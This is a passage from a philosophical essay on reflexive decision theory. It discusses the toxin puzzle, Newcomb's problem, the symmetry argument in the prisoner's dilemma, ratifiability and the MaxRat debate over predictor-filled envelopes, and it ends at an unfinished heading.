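Spohn no longer thinks that his principle covers everything an agent can coherently consider. Someone who has planned what to do in different circumstances can predict her actions from that plan. She can also predict them as she would anyone else's, by working out what she will believe and want. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn had already argued that agents should compare the states of mind in which they might later make decisions, and avoid brainwashing, for example, because it would leave them in a worse position to decide. But there he still rejected probabilities for an agent's own acts.

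His reflexive models add a variable for the decision itself, by which he means the whole state of belief, desire and intention that causes the act. The agent knows which of these states she is in and can assign probabilities to everything in the model, including her acts. Unlike his earlier models, these allow a decision to have effects that the act does not have.

The toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983, depends on such an effect. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness and no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money doesn't depend on whether the person actually drinks. By noon she has either won the money or not, so drinking can only make her ill. If she knows this in advance, it is hard to see how she can intend to drink.

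The scanner has the same role as the device in Gaifman's example, and his principle gives the same answer. The $10,000 is not a reason to drink the toxin, and nobody can form the intention to drink it just to have that intention.

Spohn disagrees. If the person decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scan's result and the drinking. She should decide to drink, because that decision brings $10,000 and some sickness, while deciding not to drink brings neither. For Spohn, really deciding includes refusing to reconsider, so she drinks the toxin at noon without further thought.

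In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy (2009) argues against a related proposal, that drinking is rational because it was rational to intend to drink. Supporters say the earlier intention gives the person a reason to drink at noon. Levy replies that she formed it only to serve her own interests, and that not drinking now serves them better. She also made no promise to anyone else. He grants that the intention was rational but denies that this makes drinking rational. Spohn's solution avoids this objection only if the decision is already settled by noon and she cannot reopen it.

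Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the agent's decision influences the prediction as well as the act, she should decide to take one box, even though the act influences nothing in the past. This requires her to have decided before the predictor made the prediction, perhaps before she had heard of the problem. He suggests that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

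Adam's bonus fits a reflexive model better than it fits Gaifman's principle. If Z. judges Adam's reasons, the bonus is an effect of Adam's decision and not of his taking one box or two, and the model can include it. But including it doesn't help Adam win it. In the toxin puzzle, there is a state of mind that earns the money, but it is difficult to get into. In the Irrational Man, any decision Adam makes because it will earn the bonus fails to earn it.

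### The Crocodile game

Stamatios Gerogiorgakis argues that an agent can obey the principle and still choose in a circle. His example is an ancient puzzle, which Spalding (2025) describes in *What Logic And Game Theory Says About The Crocodile Paradox*. A crocodile has seized a child and promises to return it if the parents correctly predict what he will do. If they predict that he will return the child, he can keep his promise whatever he does, but if they predict that he will eat it, he can't. Eating the child makes the prediction correct, so he should have returned it, and returning it makes the prediction wrong, so he had no obligation to return it.

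Gerogiorgakis turns this into a game between the parents and the crocodile. In its Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice, the parents predict that the crocodile will eat the child and he eats it. The parents will not regret this prediction, whatever the crocodile does. Their reason for making it doesn't include the fact that they choose it, so they comply with the principle. But according to Gerogiorgakis the choice is still circular, because the prediction starts the loop and keeps switching between rational and irrational.

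It isn't obvious that the parents' reasoning is circular. The crocodile has made a promise that he can't keep if they predict the worst, and if he breaks it, they face a terrible outcome but no paradox. Their choice becomes circular only if we assume that he will act on the promise, and then there is no consistent account of what their prediction leads to. The example still shows that restricting one agent's reasons can't guarantee that everyone else's conditions make sense.

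### Does the principle solve the problem?

Set theory faced a similar difficulty with the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which contains itself if and only if it doesn't. Mathematicians dealt with it by restricting which sets one may define, which they accept partly because it leaves enough sets for ordinary mathematics. *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* calls for an equally decisive principle for agents who reason about themselves. Gaifman hopes to have found one, and one test of his restriction is whether it also leaves agents with everything they need.

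Excluding one's own choice from one's reasons comes close to working if Z. judges Adam's reasons. Adam loses nothing in the Irrational Man by leaving out a bonus that he can't earn by trying, though Gaifman still has to explain the locksmith example.

The principle works less well if Z. judges the option itself. Suppose Z. writes the permissible options on a card before Adam chooses, and pays him $100 if he takes an option that isn't on it. If Gaifman is right, Z. writes "two boxes". Adam can work out that one box isn't on the card and therefore pays $110, which gives him a reason to take it. This reason is about the card and the box, not his choosing. If the principle allows this reason, one box is the better option, a perfect reasoner would not have written "two boxes", and the paradox returns.

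Gaifman could say that the reason indirectly refers to choosing, because the card lists the options it is rational to choose. Adam must then ignore the card and take $20, although on Gaifman's own view the other option would pay him $90 more. In discussing Newcomb's problem, Gaifman imagines that the agent's friends can see into the opaque box. They wish she would take both boxes, but they know something she doesn't. Nobody watching Adam knows anything about the card that he couldn't work out himself. Here the principle only forbids him to ask which option is better once the bonus is counted.

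## Comparing options by supposing each to be the rational one

Gaifman avoids the paradox by keeping the bonus out of Adam's reasons. Another approach counts the bonus, but gives each option only one payoff. Adam supposes that an option is the only rational one, works out what it would then pay, and does the same for the other option. If u(a, H(b)) is the payoff of option a when b is the only rational option, the rule is:

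Choose the option a for which u(a, H(a)) is highest.

These payoffs lie on the diagonal of a hypothesis table, from top left to bottom right, so we can call this the diagonal rule. It compares $10 for one box with $20 for two in the Irrational Man, and $110 with $120 in the Rational Man, so Adam takes two boxes in both cases.

The diagonal rule gives the same answers as Gaifman, both in these cases and in the locksmith case, where Adam has to pay $11 to open the second box in the Rational Man. The diagonal payoffs there are $110 for one box and $109 for two, so he should leave the second box shut. The bonus is in both diagonal cells of the Rational Man and in neither diagonal cell of the Irrational Man, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The two approaches disagree if Z. treats the options differently. If he pays $100 only when one box is the rational option and Adam takes it, the diagonal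 payoffs are $110 for one box and $20 for two. Adam should then take one box under the diagonal rule, but under Gaifman's principle he should still ignore the bonus and take two.

The obvious objection is that the rule ignores some of the cells. In the Irrational Man, the rule evaluates two boxes by supposing that it is the only rational option. On that supposition one box pays more, $110, yet the rule still picks two boxes. A defender can reply that an agent who is certain to choose rationally will never receive the $110. A well-known argument about the prisoner's dilemma uses the same reasoning.

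### The symmetry argument

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about their own winnings. Here is what one of them gets:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| Defect | $5 | $1 |

Defecting causally dominates cooperating, but mutual defection leaves each player $2 worse off than mutual cooperation.

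The symmetry argument aims to show that rational players would cooperate. Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, trace it to a 1966 book by Anatol Rapoport. Lawrence Davis defended a version in 1977 and 1985, which, according to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), tries to show that cooperation is rational under certain conditions even if the game is played only once. The general argument goes like this:

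1. Both players are rational, and each knows that the other is.
2. They face the same choice with the same information.
3. Exactly one option is rational for anyone in that position.
4. So either both will cooperate or both will defect.
5. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect.
6. So cooperating is the rational option.

The last step applies the diagonal rule. If the other player always takes the rational option, the table's two columns correspond to the hypotheses H(cooperate) and H(defect), and the $3 and $1 are the diagonal payoffs.

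The best-known version is in Hofstadter's *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983), which calls players superrational if they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on. Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends, each of whom made one choice that counted against all nineteen others. Everyone would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. Hofstadter had expected most of them to cooperate, and even some of those who did had other reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. The result suggests that a player can't take the first premise for granted, even among clever people, but it doesn't refute the argument, since Hofstadter can say that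 his friends weren't superrational.

Hofstadter also considers a player who has the others' answers in front of her in sealed envelopes. Defecting seems safe, because nothing she does can change what is inside. He replies that if logic leads her to defect, it has already led the others to defect. Suppose the envelopes contained answers to 507 ÷ 13, and she corrected her own answer from 49 to 39. She wouldn't think that the other answers had changed, only that she had been wrong about what they were.

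### When the players will probably match

The players may not be certain to choose alike. Suppose a player thinks that the other will make the same choice as she does with probability p, whichever choice she makes. Her expected winnings are:

Cooperate: p × $3 + (1 − p) × $0 = $3p

Defect: p × $1 + (1 − p) × $5 = $5 − $4p

Cooperating has the higher expected value when 3p > 5 − 4p, so p must be above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, gets the same threshold with prison sentences of 0, 1, 5 and 10 years.

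To state the threshold in general, let R be the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation payoff for defecting alone, and S what the lone cooperator gets. Then cooperating does better when

p > (T − S) / (T − S + R − P)

With the amounts in Newcomb's problem, this gives the 50.05 percent threshold for taking one box.

These are evidential expected values. They agree with the diagonal rule if the match is certain, but otherwise they also give weight to the cells off the diagonal. The match also needn't have anything to do with rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an accomplice who is an exact replica of the player and so is bound to do the same thing, whether or not it is rational. (Real twins do cooperate more often than strangers, but apparently not because they reason in this way.)

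David Lewis thought that fairly mild similarity between two players was enough for p to exceed the threshold when the threshold is close to one half. Gaifman objects that similar players' choices can still be independent. If we toss two identical fair coins in separate rooms, we expect about as many heads from one as from the other, but knowing how one lands doesn't help us predict the other, and they match only half the time. If p is the same for both choices, the correlation between the players' choices is 2p − 1, so a p of 5/7 requires a correlation of about 0.43. Hofstadter's friends illustrate the difference between similarity and dependence. Two of them picked at random would have given the same answer 56 percent of the time, slightly less than the 58 percent expected of two unrelated players who each defect with probability 0.7.

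Gaifman's comparison assumes that we already know the coins are fair. If two coins had the same *unknown* bias, the result of one toss would be evidence about the other. Similarly, a player who has no idea what people like her tend to do may be able to treat her own choice as a sample. But this may not give her enough evidence. If every bias is initially equally likely, the second coin matches the first with probability 2/3, which is less than the 5/7 she needs.

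### Why not defect?

Gaifman thinks the symmetry argument undermines itself, because if it succeeds, each player can get $5 by defecting. Collins concludes that cooperating can't be rational, because the decision isn't stable once the player reconsiders the alternatives. One could require this stability of every rational choice, but the objection depends on requiring it only in this case.

It also shows up in the test for consistent assignments. If cooperating is the only permissible option, defecting pays $5 and cooperating pays $3, so the assignment fails. If defecting is the only permissible option, it pays $1 and cooperating pays nothing, so the assignment passes. No other assignment passes, since defecting pays more whatever the other player does. The diagonal rule picks cooperating anyway, overriding the one consistent answer. It also picked an option that failed the test in the Irrational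 Man, but every answer failed there, so the rule at least gave Adam an option to choose.

More knowledge about the other player doesn't remove the problem. The argument's first premise is too weak as it stands, because a player may know that the other is rational but think the other takes her for a fool. The two then have different information, and she can't expect them to reason alike. To keep the symmetry, the players need common knowledge of their rationality: each must know that both are rational, know that the other knows it, and so on. But if cooperating is rational and both players can work this out, each can also infer that the other will cooperate, so the common knowledge the argument needs also makes defecting look safe.

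Hofstadter replies that the other player will have noticed this too. If it is a good reason to defect, both will defect and get $1, so rational players can never get the $5. Collins answers that the choices are causally independent, so one player's defecting does not make the other defect.

The two sides disagree about what would have happened if the player had defected. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) argues that the other player would have defected too. He assumes that players are rational, and predict each other correctly, in every possible world. So in the closest possible world where one player defects, the other has foreseen this and also defects. Fourny doesn't claim that one choice causes the other. He compares the choices to measurements on entangled particles, where he thinks a different result on one side would have meant a different result on the other, although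 neither affects the other.

If the players really are related in this way, they should cooperate. But Fourny gets this result by assuming the conditional his opponents reject. Spencer and Wells, for example, hold the past fixed when they ask what would follow from a different choice, so the envelopes would still contain what they contain now. Fourny says the players need only *believe* that they predict each other correctly in all possible worlds, even if they are wrong. This may explain why some people cooperate, but it gives someone without that belief no reason to do so.

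### Suppositions that can't be true

Hofstadter says that schoolchildren figure out what 507 divided by 13 is rather than choosing it, and he thinks players should figure out the rational choice the same way. This analogy supports the premise that only one option is rational, but it raises a problem for the diagonal rule. If facts about rationality are as necessary as facts about arithmetic, then either H(cooperate) or H(defect) is impossible, so one of the two payoffs the rule compares, $3 and $1, comes from an impossible case.

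A student who hasn't finished dividing 507 by 13 can sensibly think that if the answer is 49, a student elsewhere will get 49 too. Suppose someone will pay both students $100 if the answer is 49, and $1 if it is 39. They would be better off if it were 49, but that is no reason to think it is. The symmetry argument seems to involve the same mistake, because its conclusion that cooperating is rational rests on the fact that the players would be better off if it were.

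Payoffs are relevant to what is rational in a way that they aren't relevant to arithmetic, as a defender of the diagonal rule could point out. But an option is usually rational because of what it would itself bring about or indicate, which one-boxers and two-boxers can both accept. The diagonal rule instead evaluates an option by what would follow from its *being rational*, and this requires further argument.

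It is also unclear how to fill in the cell for an impossible hypothesis. Fourny evaluates a conditional at the closest possible world in which the supposition is true, but if the supposition is impossible, there is no such world. Conditional probability doesn't help an agent who is certain that the hypothesis is false, because the usual formula would require dividing by zero. She could make the comparison while she is still uncertain, but if it convinces her that one option is the only rational one, she can no longer repeat the calculation.

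In the prisoner's dilemma, we can avoid this problem because the payoffs depend only on what the players do. We can replace H(cooperate) with the supposition that both players cooperate, which is possible even if cooperating is irrational. This doesn't work for Adam, because Z. pays according to whether the option is rational. If Z. writes the permissible options on a card, Adam can suppose that the card says "two boxes" without supposing anything impossible. But he can also suppose that it says "two boxes" and he takes one, which pays $110. He needs a reason to ignore that combination, and the diagonal rule doesn't provide one.

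### Rational players who choose differently

Gaifman also doubts that there is always a unique rational answer. He points out that someone who solves a problem by assuming it has a unique solution may not have found a solution, unless they have established that assumption independently.

Suppose two drivers approach each other on a road with no rules. Each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both diagonal payoffs are 1, so the diagonal rule has to allow both options. But each of its calculations supposed that only one option was rational. If both are permissible, one driver can rationally keep left while the other rationally keeps right, and both get 0 instead of the 1 calculated for each option. This can happen even though the drivers have the same information and are equally rational.

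Sasidevan and Sinha report a related objection from the game theorist Ken Binmore. The symmetry argument limits the players to outcomes on the diagonal, and Binmore thinks this in effect turns two separate decisions into a single collective one. One person choosing for both players would certainly choose mutual cooperation, but each player controls only one of the two choices.

### Co-action equilibrium

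Sasidevan and Sinha think they can answer Binmore by letting the players randomize. Each player chooses a probability c of cooperating, and assumes that the other will reason in the same way and choose the same c. The players then toss their own coins, so they may end up doing different things. The expected payoff for each is:

W(c) = c² × R + c(1 − c) × (S + T) + (1 − c)² × P

The co-action equilibrium is the c that makes W as large as possible. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula becomes:

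W(c) = 3c² + 5c(1 − c) + (1 − c)² = 1 + 3c − c²

This rises all the way from 1 at c = 0 to 3 at c = 1, so both players should cooperate for certain.

The answer changes if the temptation is large. Suppose the lone defector gets 8. Then W(c) = 1 + 6c − 4c², which is highest at c = 3/4, where each player expects 3.25. This is slightly better than the 3 they would get from certain cooperation, because it is worth taking turns, as it were, at being the lone defector. When S is 0, Sasidevan and Sinha find that players should always cooperate if T is at most twice R, and otherwise should cooperate with probability

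c = (T − 2P) / (2(T − R − P))

As T grows, this falls toward one half but never reaches it.

The randomizing is a smaller departure from Hofstadter than Sasidevan and Sinha suggest. They say he has everyone choose the same action, but he had worked out the same formula, 1 + 3c − c², in his 1983 column. He arrived at cooperation with certainty because his definition of the prisoner's dilemma excludes games in which taking turns at defecting would yield more than mutual cooperation.

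Hofstadter also recommends randomizing in a game of his own. Twenty people can each claim a billion dollars by telegram, but nobody gets anything if more than one person claims. If all of them do the same thing for certain, nobody wins. Hofstadter's solution is that each person uses a die to send a telegram with probability 1/20, which gives each a little under a 2 percent chance of the prize. People object that someone whose roll comes up against sending might as well send a telegram anyway, since she has no chance otherwise. Hofstadter replies that if she does this, she never really decided to follow the die. Spohn makes a similar point about the person who decides to drink the toxin.

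Randomizing doesn't do much to meet Binmore's objection. The players can now reach any cell of the payoff table, but they are still limited to pairs of strategies with the same c. A player can also still gain by defecting. If the other player cooperates with probability 3/4 and the lone defector gets 8, defecting for certain has an expected payoff of 6.25, almost twice the 3.25 from following the equilibrium. The equilibrium also isn't always unique, contrary to Sasidevan and Sinha's claim. For the two drivers, W is 1 both when they always keep left and when they always keep right.

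### Games without symmetry

The symmetry argument doesn't apply directly if the players have different options or payoffs, because there may be no such thing as making the same choice. Fourny extends it to these games by repeatedly eliminating outcomes. His procedure requires that no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, which excludes ties like the drivers'. In this example of his, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's:

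| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee herself at least 5 by choosing F, and the column player can guarantee himself at least 3 by choosing C. Neither would knowingly accept less, so we can eliminate every outcome that gives the row player less than 5 or the column player less than 3. That leaves (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6).

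We then apply the same test to the remaining outcomes. D now guarantees the row player 6, since (6, 8) is the only outcome left in that row, and A guarantees the column player 8. This eliminates the other two outcomes and leaves (6, 8). Both players prefer it to the game's Nash equilibrium, (5, 6). Fourny proves that the procedure never leaves more than one outcome, though it sometimes leaves none, and that on symmetric games its result agrees with Hofstadter's. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the first round eliminates the two outcomes in which someone gets 0, and the second eliminates mutual defection.

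As in the prisoner's dilemma, the row player is tempted to switch. She can get 7 by switching from D to F if the column player is going to choose A. Fourny again answers that the column player would have foreseen the switch and chosen something else.

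## Testing an option on the supposition that it is chosen

The diagonal rule gives each option a single payoff, so it never compares two options on the same supposition. Another family of rules makes this comparison. The agent supposes that she has chosen an option, infers what she can about her situation from that choice, and checks whether she would still prefer the option to the alternatives. Philosophers developed these rules for problems with predictors, which cause difficulties for causal decision theory even though the payoffs don't depend on the agent's rationality.

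### Recommendations that change

*Back to ratificationism?* describes an agent choosing between a white box and a black box. She thinks the white box is equally likely to contain $1,000,000 or $1, so its expected value is $500,000.50, far more than the black box could contain. But a predictor filled the boxes, and choosing the white one would reveal that it almost certainly contains $1 while the black one contains $1,000. So the causal rule recommends the white box until she decides to take it, and then recommends the black one.

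Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, works through a version of a well-known problem called Death in Damascus. A traveler must go to Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted where she will go and is waiting there. If she goes to Damascus, there is a 90 percent chance that he is in Damascus, but if she goes to Aleppo, there is only a 60 percent chance that he is in Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 to her and dying is worth 0. If a is her credence that she will go to Aleppo, then:

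CEV(Aleppo) = 10 × [0.4a + 0.9(1 − a)] = 9 − 5a

CEV(Damascus) = 10 × [0.6a + 0.1(1 − a)] = 1 + 5a

Aleppo has the higher value if a is below 0.8. A traveler who starts out undecided, with a at 0.5, should therefore go to Aleppo, which is worth 6.5 to Damascus's 3.5. But once she is sure she is going there, Aleppo is worth 4 and Damascus 6. If she switches to Damascus, Aleppo looks better again.

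In the opposite case, Gallow replaces Death with a fairy godmother who predicts the traveler's city with the same accuracy and leaves a cake there. Now each city looks better if the traveler expects to go there. Aleppo is the better choice if a is above 0.8, and Damascus if it is below.

Some causal decision theorists think that the traveler avoiding Death should keep deliberating until a is exactly 0.8, when the two cities are equally good. Gallow objects that the causal rule treats her decision as surprising news, although she could have known from the start what she would learn by deciding. He thinks a theory should take this information into account before recommending anything.

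### Ratifiable options

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for this in the second edition of his book *The Logic of Decision*. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes it as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions. To state it, we need the causal expected value that an option x would have if the agent learned that she had chosen y:

CEV(x | y) = Σ C(K | y) × V(x and K)

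K ranges over the dependency hypotheses. When she supposes that she chooses y, the weights of the columns change, but she uses the same weights for every row. An option x is ratifiable if CEV(x | x) is at least as high as CEV(y | x) for every alternative y.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more on either supposition, so it is the only ratifiable option. Neither city is ratifiable when Death is waiting, and both are ratifiable when the godmother has left a cake, so the test needs a supplement. *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (Spencer 2019) discusses a theory in Jeffrey's spirit that ranks ratifiable options above all others and breaks ties by evidential expected value. On this theory, the traveler goes to Aleppo to avoid Death (4 against 1) and to Damascus for the cake (9 against 6).

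Spencer rejects this theory because of a case called Three Shells, which he adapts from Skyrms. A reliable predictor has put money under three shells, and the agent can take one of them:

| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell A | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| Take shell B | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Take shell C | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Only shell A is ratifiable. If she takes B or C, she will wish she had taken the other. But either way she will miss out on only a dollar, and she will still have more than the $5 under A. Spencer thinks she should take A if she is confident that she will, since the other shells are then probably empty. If she isn't confident that she will take A, he thinks taking it is impermissible.

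Oddly, the presence of shell C also changes which option the theory requires, even though nobody following the theory would take C. If the agent could choose only between A and B, both would be ratifiable, and the theory would require B because it yields $9 rather than $5. Adding C makes B unratifiable, so the theory requires A instead.

### Joy and Misery

Ratifiability compares expected values, but one can also ask directly whether an option would be permissible if the agent chose it. In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Spencer calls an option that passes this test self-conditionally permissible. A permission is elusive if the option is permissible when the agent chooses something else but would be impermissible if she chose it. On the usual causal rule, the traveler's permission to go to Aleppo seems elusive, because it disappears once she expects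 to go there.

Spencer argues that there are no elusive permissions. But he thinks an option can be impermissible and still self-conditionally permissible, meaning it would have been permissible if the agent had chosen it. He calls such an option attractively permissible. The argument comes from a moral problem about creating people.

Suppose we can create Joy, who would have a happy life, or Misery, who would have a miserable one, and our choice affects nobody else. Most people think we do nothing wrong by not creating Joy but have an obligation not to create Misery. It is hard to explain why Misery's suffering should count against creating her if Joy's happiness doesn't count in favor of creating Joy.

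Spencer starts with a theory called strong actualism, on which one option is better than another only if it is better for people who actually exist. The theory also assumes that a happy life is better for someone than never existing, and that a miserable life is worse. Who actually exists depends on what we do, and so does what is permissible:

| Decision | If we take the first option | If we take the second option |
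|---|---|---|
| Create Joy / create nobody | Only creating Joy is permissible | Both are permissible |
| Create Misery / create nobody | Only creating nobody is permissible | Both are permissible |
| Create Misery / create Equalmisery | Only creating Equalmisery is permissible | Only creating Misery is permissible |

Spencer accepts the first row. If we create Joy, doing so is better for someone, so we do what we ought to do. If we don't create her, there is nobody for whom creating her would have been better, so we do nothing wrong.

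He rejects the second row because of its last cell. If we create nobody, Misery doesn't exist, so under strong actualism, creating her doesn't count as worse, and the theory implies that we were permitted to create her. This permission is elusive, because if we had created her, we would have acted wrongly.

The third row, where Equalmisery is another person who would be just as miserable, is worse still. There is always a permissible option, but it is always the one we don't take, so we cannot act permissibly. Spencer calls this a weak dilemma, as distinct from a prohibition dilemma, where no option is permissible.

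His solution requires that an option be best both given what we actually do and given that we choose it. If any options pass both tests, only those options are permissible. Creating Misery fails the second test whatever we do, so it is never permissible. Not creating Joy is permissible if we don't create her and impermissible if we do.

This solution has a drawback when we must create either Joy or Lesserjoy, whose life would be happy but less happy than Joy's. It implies that whichever of them we create is the one we had an obligation to create, whereas many philosophers think we ought to create Joy in either case. Spencer accepts this implication because he thinks any theory that counts only actual people has it.

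### Permissions must survive their use

Spencer's general argument against elusive permissions has three premises:

1. If a fact makes an option permissible, that fact would still have held if the agent had chosen the option.
2. A fact that makes an option permissible guarantees that it is permissible.
3. If there were elusive permissions, some fact would make each of them hold.

Suppose an agent has an elusive permission. By the third premise, some fact makes the option permissible. By the first, that fact would still have held if she had chosen the option, and by the second, the option would then have been permissible. So the permission isn't elusive, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument doesn't rule out attractive permissions, because the first premise doesn't require the fact to hold if the agent chooses something else.

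The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which Spencer supports with examples about belief. Someone's record of honest dealing may make it likely that he would be a good politician. But if he came to believe this about himself, his belief might be strong evidence that he would be a bad one. In that case it seems wrong for him to believe it, even though his present evidence makes it likely, because once he believed it, his evidence would no longer support it.

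Spencer discusses the objection that permissions shouldn't depend on choices at all. Krister Bykvist points out that if they do, an agent may need to know what she will do before she can tell what is permissible, and then there is little point in deliberating. Spencer replies that she can at least narrow her options to the self-conditionally permissible ones, any of which will be permissible if she chooses it. After that she just has to pick, as she would between any equally good options. This reply seems good enough for Joy, but it wouldn't work if there were elusive permissions, because an agent could then narrow her options to the permissible ones and still go wrong by choosing one of them.

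The argument doesn't transfer directly to the traveler. Her permission to go to Aleppo depends on her credences before she decides, and those might have been the same even if she had gone there. Spencer therefore uses a different condition. The fact that an option maximizes some quantity can be her reason for choosing it only if she can know this fact both now and on the supposition that she chooses the option. Even if Aleppo has the highest expected value at the moment, that fact fails this condition, so it can't be her reason for going there.

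Spencer also needs a rule for cases where no option passes both of his tests. One proposal he considers is that no option is permissible. Another is that the agent should minimize regret, and he defines an option's regret as the amount by which it would fall short of the best alternative if the agent chose it. The traveler's regret would be 6 − 4 = 2 in Aleppo and 9 − 1 = 8 in Damascus, so on this proposal she should go to Aleppo.

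### MaxRat

David Barnett, Gallow and Abelard Podgorski all defend a rule for two options that uses the same quantities but doesn't wait for the other tests to fail. Spencer named it MaxRat, because it compares how ratifiable the options are. Let

R(x, y) = CEV(x | x) − CEV(y | x)

R(x, y) is how much better than y the agent would expect x to be if she learned that she had chosen x. It is negative if x would look worse than y. MaxRat requires her to choose x if R(x, y) is greater than R(y, x).

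When the traveler is avoiding Death, R is −2 for Aleppo and −8 for Damascus, so she should go to Aleppo. In the cake case, R is 2 for Aleppo and 8 for Damascus, so she should go to Damascus. These verdicts stay the same however confident she is about where she will go. In Newcomb's problem, R is $1,000 for taking both boxes and −$1,000 for taking one, so MaxRat requires taking both.

Gallow presents the rule as a correction to both standard theories. Evidential decision theorists favor options that would be good news of any kind, including good news about what is already in the boxes. Causal decision theorists ignore all the news an option brings. Gallow thinks the agent should ignore news about what the world has already provided but consider news about how much her choice would improve on it.

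The rule is simpler than it looks. If we write out both sides of the comparison and rearrange them, R(x, y) is greater than R(y, x) exactly when

CEV(x | x) + CEV(x | y) > CEV(y | x) + CEV(y | y)

MaxRat adds up each option's value over the two suppositions and picks the option with the higher total. The causal rule would recommend the same option to an agent who thought she was equally likely to choose either. MaxRat removes the instability by fixing her credence in each option at one half, whatever she expects to do. This raises the question of why she should reason as if she were undecided when she isn't.

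### Amelia's envelopes

In *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, Gallow defends MaxRat against an objection of this kind. Amelia must choose between two envelopes, a and b. If her fairy godfather predicted that she would take a, he put $1 in a and left b empty. If he predicted that she would take b, he put $2 in b and left a empty. She is certain that he predicted correctly.

| | Predicted a | Predicted b |
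|---|---|---|
| Take a | $1 | $0 |
| Take b | $0 | $2 |

R(a, b) is 1 and R(b, a) is 2, so MaxRat requires b. What the causal rule requires depends on what she expects to do. If she is 80 percent sure that she will take a, then a is worth 0.8 × $1 = $0.80 and b is worth 0.2 × $2 = $0.40, so the causal rule requires a. If her credence in taking a falls below two thirds, it requires b.

Spencer's rival rule for two options requires an agent to choose x if x has the higher causal expected value now and would still have it on the supposition that she chooses x. If Amelia is 80 percent sure that she will take a, then a meets both conditions and is required. The same is true of b if she is 80 percent sure that she will take b.

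The two rules therefore disagree about whether prohibitions can depend on what the agent expects. Under Spencer's rule, option a is impermissible if Amelia expects to take b, but permissible if she is confident that she will take a. MaxRat prohibits a whatever she expects, even if she is on her way to take it and has excellent reason to think it contains the only money.

Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, argues that this is a reason to reject MaxRat. He thinks it is a platitude that an agent may always knowingly choose her best option. Suppose Amelia knows that she will take a and that the prediction is correct. She can then deduce that a contains $1 and b contains nothing, but MaxRat still requires her to take b.

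Whether Amelia can know what she will choose is part of the old dispute about self-prediction. Gallow thinks she can, for example because she has firmly decided to take a and always follows through on such decisions. He accepts that MaxRat conflicts with Spencer's principle but argues that everyone else's theory does too.

### Casey's envelopes

Casey must choose between envelopes c and d, which his fairy godmother filled after predicting his choice. If she predicted c, she put $1 in c and nothing in d. If she predicted d, she put $1/ε in d and nothing in c, where ε is a small number. He is certain that she predicted correctly, and his credence that he will take c is 1 − ε.

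Let ε be 0.01. Then d contains $100 if she predicted d, and Casey is 99 percent sure that he will take c:

CEV(c) = 0.99 × $1 = $0.99

CEV(d) = 0.01 × $100 = $1

The causal rule requires d. So does Spencer's rule, because d would look even better on the supposition that Casey takes it. But suppose that he in fact takes c and that his evidence for this is good enough for knowledge. Then he knows that c contains $1 and d contains nothing, yet both rules forbid him to take c, so they conflict with the principle that Spencer used against MaxRat.

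Someone could deny that Casey knows what he will do. Gallow replies that this would also protect MaxRat, because Amelia wouldn't know what she will do either. For example, if knowledge requires certainty, Casey doesn't know what he will do because he isn't certain. But if Amelia is certain that she will take a, her credence that she will take b is zero. Her credences conditional on taking b may then be undefined, and MaxRat may give no verdict for her to violate.

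Spencer has one reply that would treat the two cases differently. In discussing another objection, he claims that nobody can know that x is better than y if y has the higher expected value. If so, Casey can't know that c is better, but Amelia can know that a is better if she is confident enough that she will take it.

Gallow gives a counterexample about height. Suppose we know that Grant is 6 feet tall and are almost certain that Emilia is 5 feet tall, but there is a probability ε that a growth ray has made her 2/ε feet tall. That possibility contributes 2 feet to her expected height, bringing it to almost 7 feet. But it seems that we can still know that Grant is taller, provided we can know that the growth ray wasn't used. Similarly, Gallow thinks it can be rational to buy insurance even if one knows that one won't need it. Spencer would have to say that if the insurance is worth buying,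 one doesn't know that one won't need it.

Spencer's reply is consistent, but it makes Casey's knowledge depend, strangely, on how much money the godmother would have put in d. If the amount were only 50 cents, c would have the higher expected value and nothing would stop Casey from knowing that c is better. Raising the amount to $100 would take away this knowledge, even though his evidence that d is empty would be just as good.

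Evidential decision theorists can't accept the principle either. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. The evidential rule forbids taking both, even if she knows she will. So if ordinary knowledge doesn't require certainty and Spencer's claim about expected value is false, Gallow is right that all of these theories sometimes forbid an agent to choose what she knows is best.

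### Imogen's envelopes

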